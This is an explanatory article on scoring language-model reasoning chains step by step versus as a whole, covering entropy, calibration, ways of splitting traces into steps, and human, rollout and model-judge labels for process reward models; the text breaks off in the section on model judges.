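# Step-level and whole-chain uncertainty in language-model reasoning

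## Two ways to judge a chain of reasoning

A large language model usually writes out intermediate text before it answers a problem with several parts. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. People and other programs can read the chain to estimate how far to trust the answer. They can give the whole chain one score, or split it into steps and score each one. Researchers have tried both approaches for catching wrong answers, picking the best of several attempts and fixing mistakes, and which works better depends on the task.

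A small sum will serve as the example throughout. A shop sells pens in boxes of 12, at 3 dollars a pen, and takes 25% off the bill. What do 4 boxes cost? Suppose a model writes:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 pens.
2. 48 × 3 = 144 dollars.
3. The discount is 25% of 144, which is 34 dollars.
4. 144 − 34 = 110 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong. A quarter of 144 is 36, so the bill should come to 108 dollars. Step 4 subtracts correctly, but it uses the wrong number from step 3, so its result is also wrong. A single mistake can spoil an answer this way because the model produces each step from the question and everything it has already written, including its mistakes.

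Longer chains have more steps that can go wrong. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, trained a Llama model to answer series of linked questions about a text, averaging 13.5 questions each. The model got 81.2% of the individual answers right, but only 16.1% of the conversations entirely right. If errors were independent, it would get every answer right in about 6% of conversations of average length. The actual figure is higher, probably because errors cluster in hard conversations and some conversations are short.

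A slip does not always lead to a wrong answer, as two variants of the pen chain show. In the first, an example of a recovered error, the model adds a line after step 3: "Wait, a quarter of 144 is 36." It then subtracts 36 and answers 108. In the second, the model keeps the discount of 34 but also subtracts incorrectly, writing 144 − 34 = 108. The second slip cancels the first, so the answer is right by luck.

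Models trained to reason at length often recover from errors and hit dead ends. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal et al., 2026) mapped which steps in a trace feed into later ones, using other language models to draw the links and judge the steps. In reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps never fed into the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer, and only 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These percentages are shares of wrong steps rather than of traces. Because a trace can run to hundreds of steps, one error that leads to a wrong answer may sit among many harmless ones.

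### The two scores

Write $q$ for the question, $s_1,\dots,s_T$ for the steps and $a$ for the final answer. A whole-chain score is one number for the lot:

$$S_{\text{whole}} = S(s_1,\dots,s_T,a \mid q)$$

A step-level score is a number for one step, given the question and the steps before it:

$$S_i = S(s_i \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Mavi and colleagues built their comparison on essentially this pair of definitions. A higher score means more confidence, and any score below a chosen threshold is flagged. Suppose the four pen steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.55 and 0.95, the whole chain scores 0.80, and the threshold is 0.70. The answer passes under whole-chain scoring, but step-level scoring flags step 3. Whole-chain scoring could also easily flag an error that step-level scoring misses, because a scorer that sees the full chain can check that 110 is not three quarters of 144, while a scorer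 that has only reached step 3 has no such total to check.

Under the condition in the second formula, step 4 deserves a high score because 144 − 34 is 110, even though 110 is the wrong price. In contrast, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit an earlier error, which leaves their own correctness ill-defined, so the paper labels prefixes instead (the chain up to step 1, up to step 2 and so on). If 1 means "contains an error", the labels for the pen chain are 0, 0, 1, 1. A label can never return to 0 under this rule, so the recovered variant still counts as erroneous at its end, despite the right answer.

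Judging the whole chain from its step scores requires choosing an aggregation rule. The chain is flagged if the rule takes the lowest of the four scores (0.55), but not if it takes their mean (0.86). The number of steps also depends on how we choose to split the text, which here is one calculation per step.

### Uncertainty, validity and correctness

Uncertainty, validity and correctness are easy to confuse when judging a chain of reasoning. Uncertainty is how widely the model's predictions spread over what it might write next. A step is valid if it is sound given the question and the earlier steps. Correctness here refers to the final answer.

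A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$. If the model gives equal probability to a discount of 36 and one of 34, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If it gives 95% to 34 and 5% to 36, the entropy drops to 0.20 because the model is more certain, even though 34 is the wrong number.

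Entropy tends to be higher when a model is wrong. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 exam questions and reports an average entropy of 0.844 nats for correct answers and 1.567 for wrong ones. But entropy can mislead in individual cases. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that low entropy can mean the model has converged on a sound result or committed too early to a bad path, while high entropy can come from useful exploration or from confusion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, similarly note that a flawed step can have high probability and a correct but unusual step can have low probability.

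High confidence in a later step can also hide doubt about an earlier one. Once the pen chain contains "34", the subtraction is easy, and the model may write 110 with near certainty even if it was unsure of 34. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem, in which uncertainty from earlier steps still affects a later step whose own predictions look confident.

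The usual measure of how well a score separates right from wrong is AUROC, the probability that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one. If two correct chains score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct chain scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Uncertainty scores can fall to chance or below on errors that a model makes consistently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) recounts results from Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew fifteen answers per question and measured semantic entropy, the spread of the answers after grouping them by meaning. Its AUROC fell from 0.8820 where the wrong answers varied to 0.4608 where every sample gave the same wrong answer. This is expected, since fifteen identical answers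 have no spread to measure. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy reached only 0.58 there because models confidently repeat the misconceptions.

Agreement among samples fails in the same way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That figure does not apply to every model. GPT-4.1 is now old, and the rate was 28% for a smaller model in the same family when it wrote out its reasoning. But the results do show that agreement is not proof of a correct answer. Fluent prose is not proof either. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' answers to a medical question. Both answers are confident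 and similar in form, but they differ on the one anatomical fact that decides the answer.

A chain of reasoning can also reach a correct answer despite an invalid step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. They found 130 clean solutions, 83 with wrong answers, and 24 with a right answer but a false step in the working. Of those 24 errors, eight were in exploratory passages or were repaired, seven were side claims, and seven were slips too small to change the result. Only two undermined the argument. In one of these, the model was asked which way a violin's resonance frequency moves and correctly answered "down", but it reasoned about an amplitude instead of the frequency.

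Other studies report much higher rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reported that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, defined as a reasoning score below 0.8. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the supplied text still reached the right answer. These numbers are not directly comparable because the papers test different models, define flaws differently, and calculate their percentages over different groups.

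Some of these right answers come from corrections like the one in the pen example, and others come from memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked models for answers without any working and found that they could often produce the right one. Such a model can write a derivation that fails halfway and then jump to the answer it already had.

### Three jobs for a score

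A score for the pen chain could be used to detect that 110 is wrong, locate the error at step 3, or help produce the right answer, 108. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, similarly separates detection, localization and correction. The third use is broader here than Li's correction task, because a better answer can come from choosing another attempt as well as from repairing this one.

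For detection, AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but anyone running a system has to pick one, so the false-positive rate at a fixed recall is more practical. If 10 of 100 chains are wrong, a threshold that flags 9 of those 10 has a recall of 0.9. If it also flags 27 of the 90 correct chains, its false-positive rate is 0.30.

Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose ten answers carry a confidence of 0.8 and ten carry 0.6, and six are right in each group. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling cases apart. If 60% of answers are right, a score that gives every answer 0.6 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. *Measurement Validity and Representation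 Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. Yet the signal based on the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution (power to separate cases) of the confidence the model stated in words.

A model can detect that a solution is wrong without locating the error. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics solutions without seeing the reference answers. Their mean balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed, was 0.637, but they named the correct first false step in only 26.1% of the faulty solutions. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844. Simply comparing each final answer with the answer key scores higher, at 0.888, but cannot locate errors because it ignores the reasoning.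 *MedHal-Loc* (2026) found the same gap between detecting and locating errors in medical text, where a detector with the second-best average F1 score for spotting wrong responses located the errors no better than chance.

Choosing among attempts requires a procedure as well as a score. Majority voting samples several chains and returns the most common answer. If five chains for the pen problem give 108, 110, 108, 144 and 108, it returns 108. Best-of-N samples N chains and returns the answer from the highest-scoring chain. If the chain ending in 110 scores 0.91 and the other four score lower, best-of-5 returns 110.

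A scorer can be better at choosing among complete solutions but worse at finding errors in them. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained several process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One learned from human labels of step correctness, and another from rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a partial solution to see whether any reaches the right answer. The rollout-trained model did slightly better in best-of-8 selection, with 65.9% accuracy against 64.9%, though plain majority voting beat both at 66.2%. It was much worse at finding the first wrong step, with an F1 score (here combining accuracy on faulty and on clean solutions) of 40.1 against 56.5, despite having more than three times as much training data. The training labels may explain this gap, since rollouts give a wrong step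 a good label if a continuation from it still reaches the right answer.

Good calibration does not guarantee good choices either. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each vote by the model's confidence in its own chain. The best-calibrated score, with an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling, helped least: ten weighted samples matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with 10% fewer samples. Another score, with an ECE of 0.030, reduced the number of samples by 46%. They explain this with a hypothetical model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. A score that gives every answer 0.95 or 0.05 accordingly is perfectly calibrated but useless for voting, because all the answers to any one question get the same weight.

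Correcting errors is also a separate ability from detecting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to find mistakes but could often fix them once told where they were. Li later tested some older models on their own wrong answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%. Li suggests that some models fix errors by solving the problem again, without identifying what went wrong. The test covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones under the same procedure.

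## Where one step ends and the next begins

A program that scores steps must first split the text into steps, and different splitting rules can give very different numbers of steps. Suppose a model prints the pen chain as four numbered lines with no blank lines between them. Cutting at every newline gives four steps, with one calculation in each. Cutting only at blank lines leaves the whole chain as one step. *PACR* (2025), a method that rewards models for individual steps during training, starts a new step at a newline or at a full stop followed by a space. That rule gives eight steps here, because it also cuts after the "1.", "2." and so on that start the lines, which makes four of the steps bare numerals.

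The blank-line rule treats the whole pen chain as one step, so scoring its steps is the same as scoring the chain. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) covers this case in its definitions, which treat an outcome reward model as a process reward model whose only step is the entire text.

### Markers, lines and sentences

Chains are easiest to split when the model has numbered its steps. Developers can ask a model to write "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, or fine-tune it to do so, as *PDCR* (2026) describes, and then search for the pattern. The search fails if the model formats its steps differently. It would find nothing in the pen chain, where steps are numbered in the form "3." rather than "Step 3:". Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reproduced a reliability test by Zhao that looks for these markers and, if there are none, splits at blank lines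 or sentences instead. With this fallback, two chains in the same experiment can have quite different kinds of steps.

Blank lines are the more common choice. Reasoning models tend to leave one between thoughts without being told to. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, judged paragraph breaks to be the most widely adopted rule in the literature and used them to split the output of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Harder problems had more steps, but the steps were about the same length. The number of steps per chain ranged from 14 on school arithmetic to 469 on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, while the average step length stayed between 28 and 39 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on all five datasets.

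A program that searches tokens instead of text for a bare blank line can miss some blank lines, because one token may contain both a full stop and the blank line after it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) avoids this by collecting every token that contains two consecutive newlines. This search missed no blank lines in 92,448 chains totaling 577 million tokens, because none was split across two tokens.

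In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) split the output of reasoning models at blank lines and sorted the segments into 17 kinds of mental process, such as deduction, planning and self-checking. They tuned a language model's instructions against expert labels, then had it do most of the labelling. They found exactly one kind of process in 82.2% of segments, two in about 16%, and more than two in 2%. But a segment with only one kind of process can still contain several steps. For example, a paragraph with five lines of algebra counts as one kind, deduction, though any of the lines could be wrong.

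They also split 100 randomly chosen chains into sentences. The share of units with a single process rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the number of units per chain rose from 111.7 to 182.3. By these figures, the average chain went from about 30 mixed units to about 20, but had 71 more units to label. The distribution of processes stayed much the same. Deduction increased the most, by 6.15%, because long derivations were split into separate sentences.

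Splitting a chain into steps at blank lines fails when the model doesn't print them. Cochran ran four models on two sets of mathematics problems, cut their chains at blank lines and sampled answers after each step, to test whether the way those answers settle predicts correctness. Cochran excluded problems with fewer than two steps that gave a readable answer. The share excluded ranged from 0% for a DeepSeek reasoning model to 14.0% for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

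The cause was a mismatch between the study's prompt and its program. The prompt asked for each reasoning step on its own line. Mistral separated the steps with single newlines, as asked, but the program treated the result as one block. In a sample of 100 Mistral chains, 14 failed the two-step requirement, and all 14 had at least two units when Cochran split them at newlines.

The chains that stayed in the study had coarse steps too. Mistral's chains had a median of 2 steps when split at blank lines and 8 when split at newlines. For Qwen2.5-7B, the medians were 7 and 25. A chain passes the test only if uncertainty falls at every step, so a chain with two or three steps has few chances to fail. On GSM8K, 69.3% of Mistral's chains passed and 56.3% of Qwen's, a gap that Cochran attributes partly to Mistral's shorter sequences. Cochran planned to repeat the analysis with other splitting rules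 but did not, so we don't know how far the findings depend on the blank-line rule.

Cochran also allowed at most 8 units per chain. Each measuring point needs five sampled continuations, so a chain with 40 units would have required about 205. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, between 46.4% and 55.6% of Qwen's chains had at least 8 units, depending on the length limit, and the longest had 55. Cochran merged everything from the eighth unit on into one, so a 55-unit chain became seven ordinary steps and an eighth containing the other 48. An error in that last step can hardly be located, and the uncertainty measured at the end of such a chain is not comparable with that of a short one.

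Splitting at single newlines would have worked for Mistral's chains, but it breaks up any calculation that runs over several lines. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) identifies code as a domain where this conflict is acute. The first line of a loop, for instance, is hard to judge right or wrong before the rest of the loop is written. Splitting at sentences has a similar weakness, since a mathematical step often takes more than one sentence, and it also has the problem with full stops that the pen chain shows.

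Another approach is to split the chain at words that signal a change of direction. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, started a new unit at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and had the model finish the problem again from the end of each unit. They treat a chain with none of these words as one unit, so the original pen chain would not be split. The recovered variant would be split at "Wait, a quarter of 144 is 36". This separates the error from its correction, although the first unit still mixes two correct calculations with the wrong discount. Matching whole words in the text is safer here than matching tokens, because the same word can appear as different tokens. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) lists several tokens for "but" that differ only in capitals or attached punctuation.

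### Cutting where the model is unsure

Punctuation is a poor guide to where a model could have taken another path. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead split the reasoning where the model's confidence in its next word drops. They trained process reward models on these steps and report construction costs over 30% below those of existing open models. *PRPO* (2026) similarly splits at the $k$ tokens with the highest entropy, subject to a minimum distance between them.

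In the pen chain, such a rule might cut in the middle of step 3, just before the model writes "34". That would mark the point where the model chooses the number, but it would also separate the wrong number from its calculation. Belkhiter and colleagues make the same complaint about entropy-based cuts, which often separate equations that belong together. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which are not always available.

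Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntroCoT*, tested whether the position of the cuts matters. Their aim was to remove solutions with bad reasoning from training data. DeepSeek-R1 first computes the entropy at each token, and the program keeps the highest values. It then divides the solution into three equal parts and shares out $N$ segments in proportion to the number of high-entropy tokens in each part:

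$$s_i = N \cdot \frac{r_i}{r_1+r_2+r_3}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of high-entropy tokens in part $i$. If the three parts have 4, 12 and 4 such tokens and $N$ is 5, they get 1, 3 and 1 segments. Within each part, the program picks high-entropy tokens that lie far apart to mark the cuts. A smaller model then continues the solution eight times from each cut. The solution stays in the training set only if the share of correct answers never falls from one cut to the next.

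Li and colleagues trained two models on two datasets this way and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over the four combinations, accuracy was 34.3% with the full method, 31.1% with no filtering and 30.9% with random cuts. They credit the entropy-guided cuts for the gain, but a version that kept the entropy step and dropped the spacing rule scored only 30.7%, no better than random cuts. They did not test evenly spaced cuts that ignore entropy, so the spacing alone could account for the improvement. The filters also kept different amounts of data, which makes the results harder to compare. The method took substantial compute, with the entropy calculation running on 64 GPUs and the continuations on 96.

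### Chunks that a model marks

A language model can also do the cutting. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, turned to this after finding that models often put blank lines before and after an equation, which separates it from the sentence that introduces it. They gave a model three rules for dividing a chain into chunks:

- **One purpose.** A chunk does a single job, such as setting up an equation or completing a calculation.
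- **Logical cohesion.** Its lines form one continuous line of reasoning.
- **Clear transition.** A new chunk starts when the work enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

The model applied these rules to existing chains without changing their wording. Xiong and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on the results so that it marks its own chunks as it writes. They report no loss in its performance and far fewer steps per chain. According to Belkhiter and colleagues, prompting a model to insert special markers without such training is unreliable and can introduce mistakes.

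One of their examples, a problem about complex numbers, shows a benefit and a drawback of letting the model divide its own reasoning. When the text is cut at blank lines, one step reads in full "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which can't be judged right or wrong. The model's own chunk joins this line to the equations that follow, so there is something to check. But one of those equations is false. With $z = x + yi$, the model simplifies $z - i + 2$ to $(x+2) + yi$ instead of $(x+2) + (y-1)i$. Cutting at blank lines puts that equation in a step by itself, but the model's chunk includes several other lines, so a low score for the chunk would not show a reader which line to fix.

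### Fixed windows and natural units

The crudest rule cuts the text after a set number of tokens, regardless of meaning. It works on any text and limits the number of units. One family of methods for choosing among answers uses confidence over such windows. Scores for arbitrary blocks can still be useful. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a trained model scores each block of a solution, and continuing from the highest-scoring blocks gave better accuracy than continuing from random ones.

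However, large windows can erase a signal. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* tests a measure of smoothness based on how often the average entropy of a step rises or falls sharply from one step to the next. A change counts as sharp if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average change. The method picks the chain with the fewest sharp changes out of five per problem.

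When chains from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were split into steps at blank lines, the smoothest chains were right on 53% of AIME problems and the least smooth on 27%. Splitting at transition words narrowed the gap to 47% and 37%, and splitting into windows of 2,048 tokens closed it, with both at 40%. The windows produced ties for all nine combinations of model and contest. The paper treats its findings as robust to the change of rule because a tie does not reverse the expected order, but a tie means the measure no longer separates good chains from bad ones.

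Arithmetic probably explains the ties. In a set of $n$ numbers, none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, so a change can exceed the threshold of three only if there are at least 11 changes. That requires 12 windows, or more than 22,528 tokens. A shorter chain cannot have any sharp changes under this definition, however erratic its reasoning.

When an agent uses tools, its actions can mark where steps end. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions from evidence, defines a step as a thought plus the action that follows it, either a search or an answer. Each step then has a visible result, and a scorer can check whether a search was sensible given the evidence so far. This rule can't divide a chain without actions, and the thought before a single search may still contain several claims.

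### How large should a step be?

An error in a large step is harder to spot among the correct text around it. Small steps locate errors more precisely, but each needs its own judgement, many contain no claim to check, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return* argues for an intermediate size, the complete reasoning operation. The credit assigned to single tokens depends on how the text is split into tokens, while the total credit for the operation stays the same.

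Cost matters most when a system has to pick the best of many attempts. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) models it with a setting $g$ that runs from 0 (check only the finished solution) to 1 (check every step). With a budget $C$, the number of attempts is

$$N(g) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{gen}} + c_0 + c_1 g}$$

where $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of writing a solution, $c_0$ the basic cost of checking it and $c_1$ the extra cost of checking every step. If these are 10, 1 and 9, a budget of 220 pays for 20 attempts with one check each, or 11 with full checking. The model assumes that finer checking is at least as accurate, so the question is whether the extra accuracy is worth nine lost attempts.

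Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, measured the trade-off by keeping the verifier fixed and varying how often it ran, from every step to every fourth step, with steps separated by blank lines. At each check, the system keeps the best partial solutions. It extends each one by $g-1$ steps, where $g$ is the number of steps between checks, then writes $B$ alternatives for the next step and checks those. The method is ordinary beam search if it checks every step and best-of-N if it checks only at the end.

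If the system checks $B$ alternatives every $g$ steps, each path it keeps in a solution of $L$ steps requires about $\frac{L}{g}(g-1+B)$ written steps and $\frac{L}{g}B$ checks. With 12 steps and 4 alternatives, checking every step means writing 48 steps and making 48 checks. Checking every third step cuts this to 24 written steps and 16 checks. Much of the saving is in writing, because the system drops weak paths before extending them.

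The table gives the paper's results on MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing solutions and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model checking them. The researchers chose the interval in the last column using a separate set of 250 problems. The numbers in brackets show compute in the paper's relative units.

| Attempts per problem | Best-of-N | Check every step | Tuned interval |
|---|---|---|---|
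| 64 | 87.6% (11,952) | 87.0% (12,010) | 90.1% (6,145) |
| 128 | 87.4% (23,904) | 89.3% (24,021) | 90.1% (12,290) |
| 256 | 87.2% (47,808) | 88.8% (48,042) | 90.4% (28,189) |

The saving in compute is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. One percentage point is only five problems here, and a more varied form of beam search came within a point of the tuned interval in every row, using the same compute as checking every step. Frequent checks were often redundant, since more than half of the pairs of scores taken two steps apart differed by less than 1% of the score range.

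No single interval was best for every model. Llama-3.2-3B, which is weaker at mathematics, did best on MATH-500 with a check at every step. Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better once the budget was large enough. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps more on AIME, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable there. A longer interval also changes the search itself, because the system writes longer stretches without considering alternatives. These results concern how often to check during a search, and they leave open which step size is best for finding an error in a finished chain.

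A better way of dividing reasoning into steps can't make up for a poor way of scoring them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports attempts to reward individual steps during training, with boundaries at sentences, newlines or explicit tags. None of these attempts gave a useful training signal across three model sizes and two datasets. The difficulty was deciding what to reward within a step, and a plausible answer for linear algebra differed greatly from one for logic.

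## How a step is identified as wrong

To train or test a step-level scorer, researchers need chains with the wrong steps already labeled. The labels can come from people, a second language model, or a program that samples continuations from each step. Researchers can also insert the errors themselves. These methods often give the same step different labels, and a scorer that does well against one kind of label can do badly against another.

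### Human labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Labellers gave each step +1, 0 or −1. A step earned 0 if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and +1 if it also moved the solution forward. Everything else got −1, including true statements that made no sense at that point or skipped too much to check. Users of the data can decide whether to count 0 as good or bad.

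The first three steps of the pen chain would get +1, +1 and −1. The fourth would get no label, because for about 95% of the dataset the labellers stopped at the first −1. Other schemes also label the steps after an error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, and as correct if it drops or repairs that error. Under this rule, step 4 of the pen chain is a propagated error, while the line "Wait, a quarter of 144 is 36" in the recovered variant is correct.

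PRM800K's labels are good but noisy. To qualify, labellers had to reach 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels on a trial of 30 questions. Lightman and colleagues also skewed the sample on purpose. They mostly showed labellers wrong-answer solutions that their best scorer so far had rated highly, since the scorer must have missed a mistake in each of them. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer, though 73.1% of the steps are correct.

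### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that much later work reports results on. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. A method has to identify the first wrong step, or answer −1 if every step is sound. For the pen chain, the correct answer is 2, which means the third step because the benchmark counts from 0. To make the steps more uniform, Zheng and colleagues deleted all line breaks and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model insert new ones between logically complete steps.

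Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and up to two more joined if needed until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly for lack of agreement. Among the rest, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions from GSM8K, a school arithmetic set, but on only 47.8% of the faulty ones from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The experts had worked reference solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had withheld from their own labellers to avoid tying them to one method. Because the benchmark leaves out the most contentious solutions, real chains are probably harder to judge.

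The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{faulty}}\,A_{\text{sound}}}{A_{\text{faulty}}+A_{\text{sound}}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of $A_{\text{faulty}}$, the share of faulty chains whose first error the method locates exactly, and $A_{\text{sound}}$, the share of sound chains that it passes. A method that flags every chain or none scores zero, because one of the two shares is zero. When the shares differ, F1 is pulled toward the lower one. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-72B located 19.0% of the first errors and passed 96.3% of the sound chains, which gives an F1 of 31.7%, compared with an ordinary mean of 57.7%.

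Among solutions with the right answer, the experts still found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but they show that any labelling method that works backwards from the final answer can miss wrong steps.

Human labels also depend on what the labellers agree to call an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas *LeanPRM* (2026) uses stricter labels grounded in formal proof checking. The paper compares two 4-billion-parameter verifiers trained with the same recipe and budget. The one trained on PRM800K scored 8.1 points higher on ProcessBench, while the one trained on the stricter labels scored 4.1 to 14.4 points higher on four other benchmarks. One reason for the split is the difference in conventions, and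 another is that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K.

### Labels from rollouts

Expert labels are expensive, so many groups estimate them by Monte Carlo methods instead. A model, called the completer, continues the solution $K$ times from the end of step $t$. The label is the share of continuations whose answer $a^{(k)}$ matches the known right answer $a^*$:

$$\hat c_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\!\left[a^{(k)} = a^*\right]$$

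*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this a soft estimate. The hard version is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. Suppose a completer continues the pen chain eight times from each step, with these results:

| After step | Rollouts that reach 108 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 pens) | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
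| 2 (144 dollars) | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 (discount of 34) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 (110 dollars) | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0 |

The soft label drops sharply at step 3, where the error is. The hard label marks step 3 as correct because two of the eight rollouts corrected the discount to 36. It therefore places the first error at step 4, even though the subtraction there is valid. One rollout after step 2 also went wrong, although the chain had no errors up to that point.

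Both versions estimate how likely this particular completer is to reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. That likelihood depends on the completer as much as on the step, because a strong model can recover from a bad step and any model can fail after a good one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe this as the difference between a process reward model, which judges the current step, and a value model, which predicts eventual success. Training a process reward model on rollout labels therefore largely produces a value model.

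In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench to see how the rollout labels go wrong. They had four open models make eight rollouts per step, and solve each question 16 times from scratch to measure its difficulty for that model. Rollouts that placed the error too early were mostly on questions the model seldom solved. With the stronger Qwen model, late placements were mostly on questions it usually solved, because it kept correcting the mistakes until there were too many. With Llama, late placements were spread more evenly across easy and hard questions. On the easier questions, rollouts usually placed the error near the true step, but often not exactly on it.

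They then tried to correct for the completer's ability by dividing each soft label by the completer's success rate on the question from scratch, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem half the time from scratch and also half the time after step 2, the adjusted label for step 2 is 1, because the step didn't lower the chance of success. The adjustment needs a decent estimate of the success rate from scratch, and it can't help with a question the completer never solves.

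Chance adds more noise to the labels. If a single rollout has probability $r$ of reaching the right answer, a step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-r)^K$ after $K$ rollouts. With eight rollouts, a bad step from which the completer recovers only one time in twenty still passes 34% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this kind of model and treats a positive label as unreliable when $r$ is below a set threshold. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a scorer to estimate both a score and its spread, then subtracts half a standard deviation from the score before deciding whether the step passes.

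More rollouts would reduce the effect of chance, but they take a lot of compute. Eight rollouts for each of ten steps already means 80 continuations for one solution. Even a million rollouts would only give a better estimate of how often continuations from a step reach the correct answer, which is different from whether the step itself is correct.

### Model judges and planted errors

A language model can also judge whether each step is correct, without rollouts or a known answer. A single reading isn't very reliable. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. A single reading agreed with them on 76% of steps. Voting on each step separately across several readings raised agreement to 89%.

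Giving the judge the reference answer can bias it. According to *ScalePRM*, the judge tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to fail sound steps when the final answer was wrong. The effect on the trained scorer was modest. A scorer trained on the step votes reached 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a judge with the reference answer.

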